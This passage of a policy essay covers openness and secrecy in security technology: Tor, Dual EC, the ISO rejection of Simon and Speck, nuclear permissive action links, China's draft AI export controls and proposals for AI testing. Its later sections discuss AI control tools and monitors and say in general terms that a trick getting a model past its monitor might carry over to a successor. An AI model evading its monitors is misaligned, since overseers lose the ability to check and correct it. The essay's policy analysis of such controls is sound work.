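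The Naval Research Laboratory had a more unusual reason to be open, since it needed civilians to use its technology so that military users could hide among them. In the 1990s its researchers invented onion routing, the method behind the anonymity network Tor. A message on Tor usually passes through three relays, computers that each remove one layer of encryption. The first relay receives the sender's address and the last receives the destination, but neither receives both. If the Navy had been the network's only user, anyone who saw a connection coming out of it would have known it came from the Navy. Civilians would have had little reason to trust the network if they could not read its code.

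Openness also brought in volunteers to run relays. An adversary who controls a share *c* of the network's capacity has roughly a *c*² chance of controlling the relays at both ends of a particular connection. With a tenth of the capacity, the chance is about 1 per cent, and each new honest relay lowers it.

Tor caused the government more trouble than SELinux did, because it also hides criminals and foreign agents. In a presentation that leaked in 2013, the NSA conceded that it would never be able to identify all Tor users all the time. The NSA was attacking a network that the Navy had invented and other parts of the government were still funding.

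### After a breach of trust

Dual EC, the random number generator with an apparent NSA trapdoor, had damaged NIST's reputation as well as the NSA's. NIST asked seven outside experts to review how it developed cryptographic standards. They included Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, and Steven Lipner, who had managed the VAX kernel project. In their reports of July 2014, the experts urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice itself and reject it when necessary. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA. In 2016 NIST published new rules for developing standards openly and began the contest that produced the quantum-resistant algorithms.

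That contest showed how long public checking can take. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. Months later, two other researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for agreeing on keys, in about an hour. Both designs had been public for more than four years. If NIST had adopted either one quickly, people would have been using it when researchers broke it.

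The NSA found it harder to regain trust abroad. In 2013 it published Simon and Speck, two families of fast ciphers for small devices. The US delegation proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2014. The NSA said this was meant to let the Pentagon buy secure equipment on the commercial market. Two of the designers became editors of the proposed standard, and opponents said they treated the ciphers' inclusion as already decided. They released a design document only in 2017, and it relied mostly on outsiders' research.

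Much of the argument was about safety margins. If a cipher has *R* rounds and the best attack reaches *r* of them, its margin is

(R − r) / R

The designers put the margins at around 30 per cent on average and always above 25. ISO's experts tried to reconstruct these figures from the design document. They estimated that an attack could reach 18 rounds of a 22-round version of Speck, leaving a margin of 18 per cent, and that the other versions of Speck had smaller margins. Nobody had broken the full ciphers. Experts also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of others. The editors declined to answer. The NSA has stated that it knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers, but outsiders cannot check this.

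ISO looks for broad agreement among countries and treats a two-thirds majority as a minimum. Three ballots went 15–8, 15–7 and 14–8 in favour (65, 68 and 64 per cent). In April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four to continue it, and four abstained. The committee said there was not enough confidence in the ciphers, but stressed that it was not declaring them insecure.

The NSA still got part of what it wanted. Its *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* records that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags, small chips that identify goods. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in 2024. The main committee's refusal was a change from the 1970s, when outsiders accepted DES without knowing the reasons for its design. By 2018, outsiders remembered Dual EC and had other ciphers to choose from.

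### The lock on the bomb

A government may also want a rival to have its safety technology, such as the permissive action link, a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The lock does not stop a president who is entitled to the code from using the weapon. Later models disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. If a lock had a six-digit code and allowed ten guesses, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of opening it.

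President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where allied troops could have seized them. His officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have them, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, explained the locks' purpose in a public speech without revealing their circuits. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is unclear how much the speech contributed.

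Sharing the locks with Pakistan was harder. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, training and other help for guarding Pakistan's arsenal. It did not provide the locks. American lawyers worried that doing so would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and engineers might have had to discuss the design of the weapons. Some Pakistanis suspected that an American lock would contain a hidden switch to disable their bombs. Pakistan says it has developed its own locks.

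In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology. He argues that these decisions depend largely on how complex the technology is. A speech can convey a simple idea, but engineers have to pass on the practical knowledge behind a complex system in person. Such contact could expose weapons secrets, so it requires scientists on both sides who have learned to trust each other. American and Russian laboratories had this kind of relationship when they worked together on nuclear security from 1994 to 2005. Similar exchanges with China began in 1994 but ended in 1999 amid accusations of spying. Ding's explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because there are only a few cases and the countries differed in many other ways.

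Some AI control tools resemble the 1962 lock. One government could tell another that a military AI agent should stop acting if it loses contact with its operators, or that two officers should approve any change to its permissions. It could publish the whole design, because the security depends on the keys. The same is true of logs that reveal tampering and of a verified gateway between a sandbox and the outside world.

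Monitors are more like the later locks. The general idea is easy to share, but engineers have to adjust a monitor to a particular agent by studying its records, which might reveal military plans. Interpretability tools are even harder to share, since a probe is built from one model's internal numbers and rarely works on another without new training. A rival could copy the method from a published paper, but to get help applying it to its own model, it would have to let foreigners inspect that model.

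AI safety technology would probably arouse the same suspicion Pakistan had. An army would be reckless to install a rival's monitor, because the monitor would have access to everything the army's AI agents did. Publishing code for a rival to inspect and rebuild is therefore more promising than giving it a finished product, though publication would not show whether the rival used the code. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either side to reveal a secret, but neither can easily check that the other is complying.

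### China's draft export controls

Export rules can block this kind of sharing even when both developers want it. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry told reporters that one aim was to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with it. It would also ban exports of agents that serve national defence (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

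The restriction on technology for finding flaws could directly affect AI control, because engineers can use the same technology to look for holes in a sandbox. It is less clear whether the draft would cover monitors. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) describes the AI technologies broadly as models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and leaves the exact scope to an annex. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before transferring or licensing any listed technology abroad.

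The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Xinhua reports that new open-source releases and work on international standards would qualify for automatic licences. On paper, this is a more liberal starting point than in the United States in the 1990s, when researchers had to fight for years to publish encryption code online. Companies would still have to apply for the licences, however, and officials could change the rules later.

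AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces. A foreign institute could therefore test a restricted model's answers over the internet. To study the model's internal numbers, the institute would normally need a copy, and getting one might require a licence.

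### Proposals for AI testing

Reformers could borrow from these arrangements to make American AI testing more open. Executive Order 14409 put the NSA in charge of deciding which models need early review. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would add outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, though officials would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu accepts that the extra review would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

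However, the centres depend on the government instead. In 2014, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute attacked the Tor network in Pentagon-funded work. The FBI later obtained information about Tor users from them by subpoena. Such a centre could competently criticise an AI developer and still be reluctant to contradict the NSA. Adding university researchers with clearances would help, but they would not be free to publish what they found.

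Liu would also have NIST, advised by the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early, based on the functions a company performs. Rejected companies could then point to the criteria when they object. But criteria broad enough to publish might cover thousands of electricity firms, banks and hospitals. Officials would still have to choose among them, and nobody could tell from the criteria why one bank got a model before another.

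A more ambitious reform would put a civilian agency in charge of the tests, with the NSA as one adviser. NIST ran the AES contest this way. But NIST was also formally in charge when it adopted Dual EC, and the 2014 review found that it needed more experts of its own. Its small AI testing centre would probably defer to the NSA on anything difficult. The AES contest also succeeded partly because outsiders did most of the checking. They could not do the same for AI tests if the models and results were classified.

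Testers could publish their methods and keep only the test tasks secret, as IARPA did in TrojAI, but outsiders could not then check the quality of those tasks. One faulty task in a hundred would hardly matter, but many could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Testers could release old tasks each year for outsiders to check, though a realistic hacking task may contain a method that still works against real computers.

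Time limits on classification would help with that problem. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials who classify information must choose a date or event for releasing it. The default is ten years, but a frontier model can be out of date within a year. A shorter limit for AI test results might require release after a year, or soon after the developer has fixed any weakness the tests found, unless an official gives a written reason for delay.

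Some old results can still do harm, because developers reuse their training methods, and a trick that gets one model past its monitor might work on its successor. Officials would sometimes need an extension, and extensions can become routine, as they have for secrecy orders on patents. An outside panel could decide on extensions instead. The government already has an interagency panel that hears declassification appeals and often overrules the agency that wanted to keep a document secret, but it can take years to decide.
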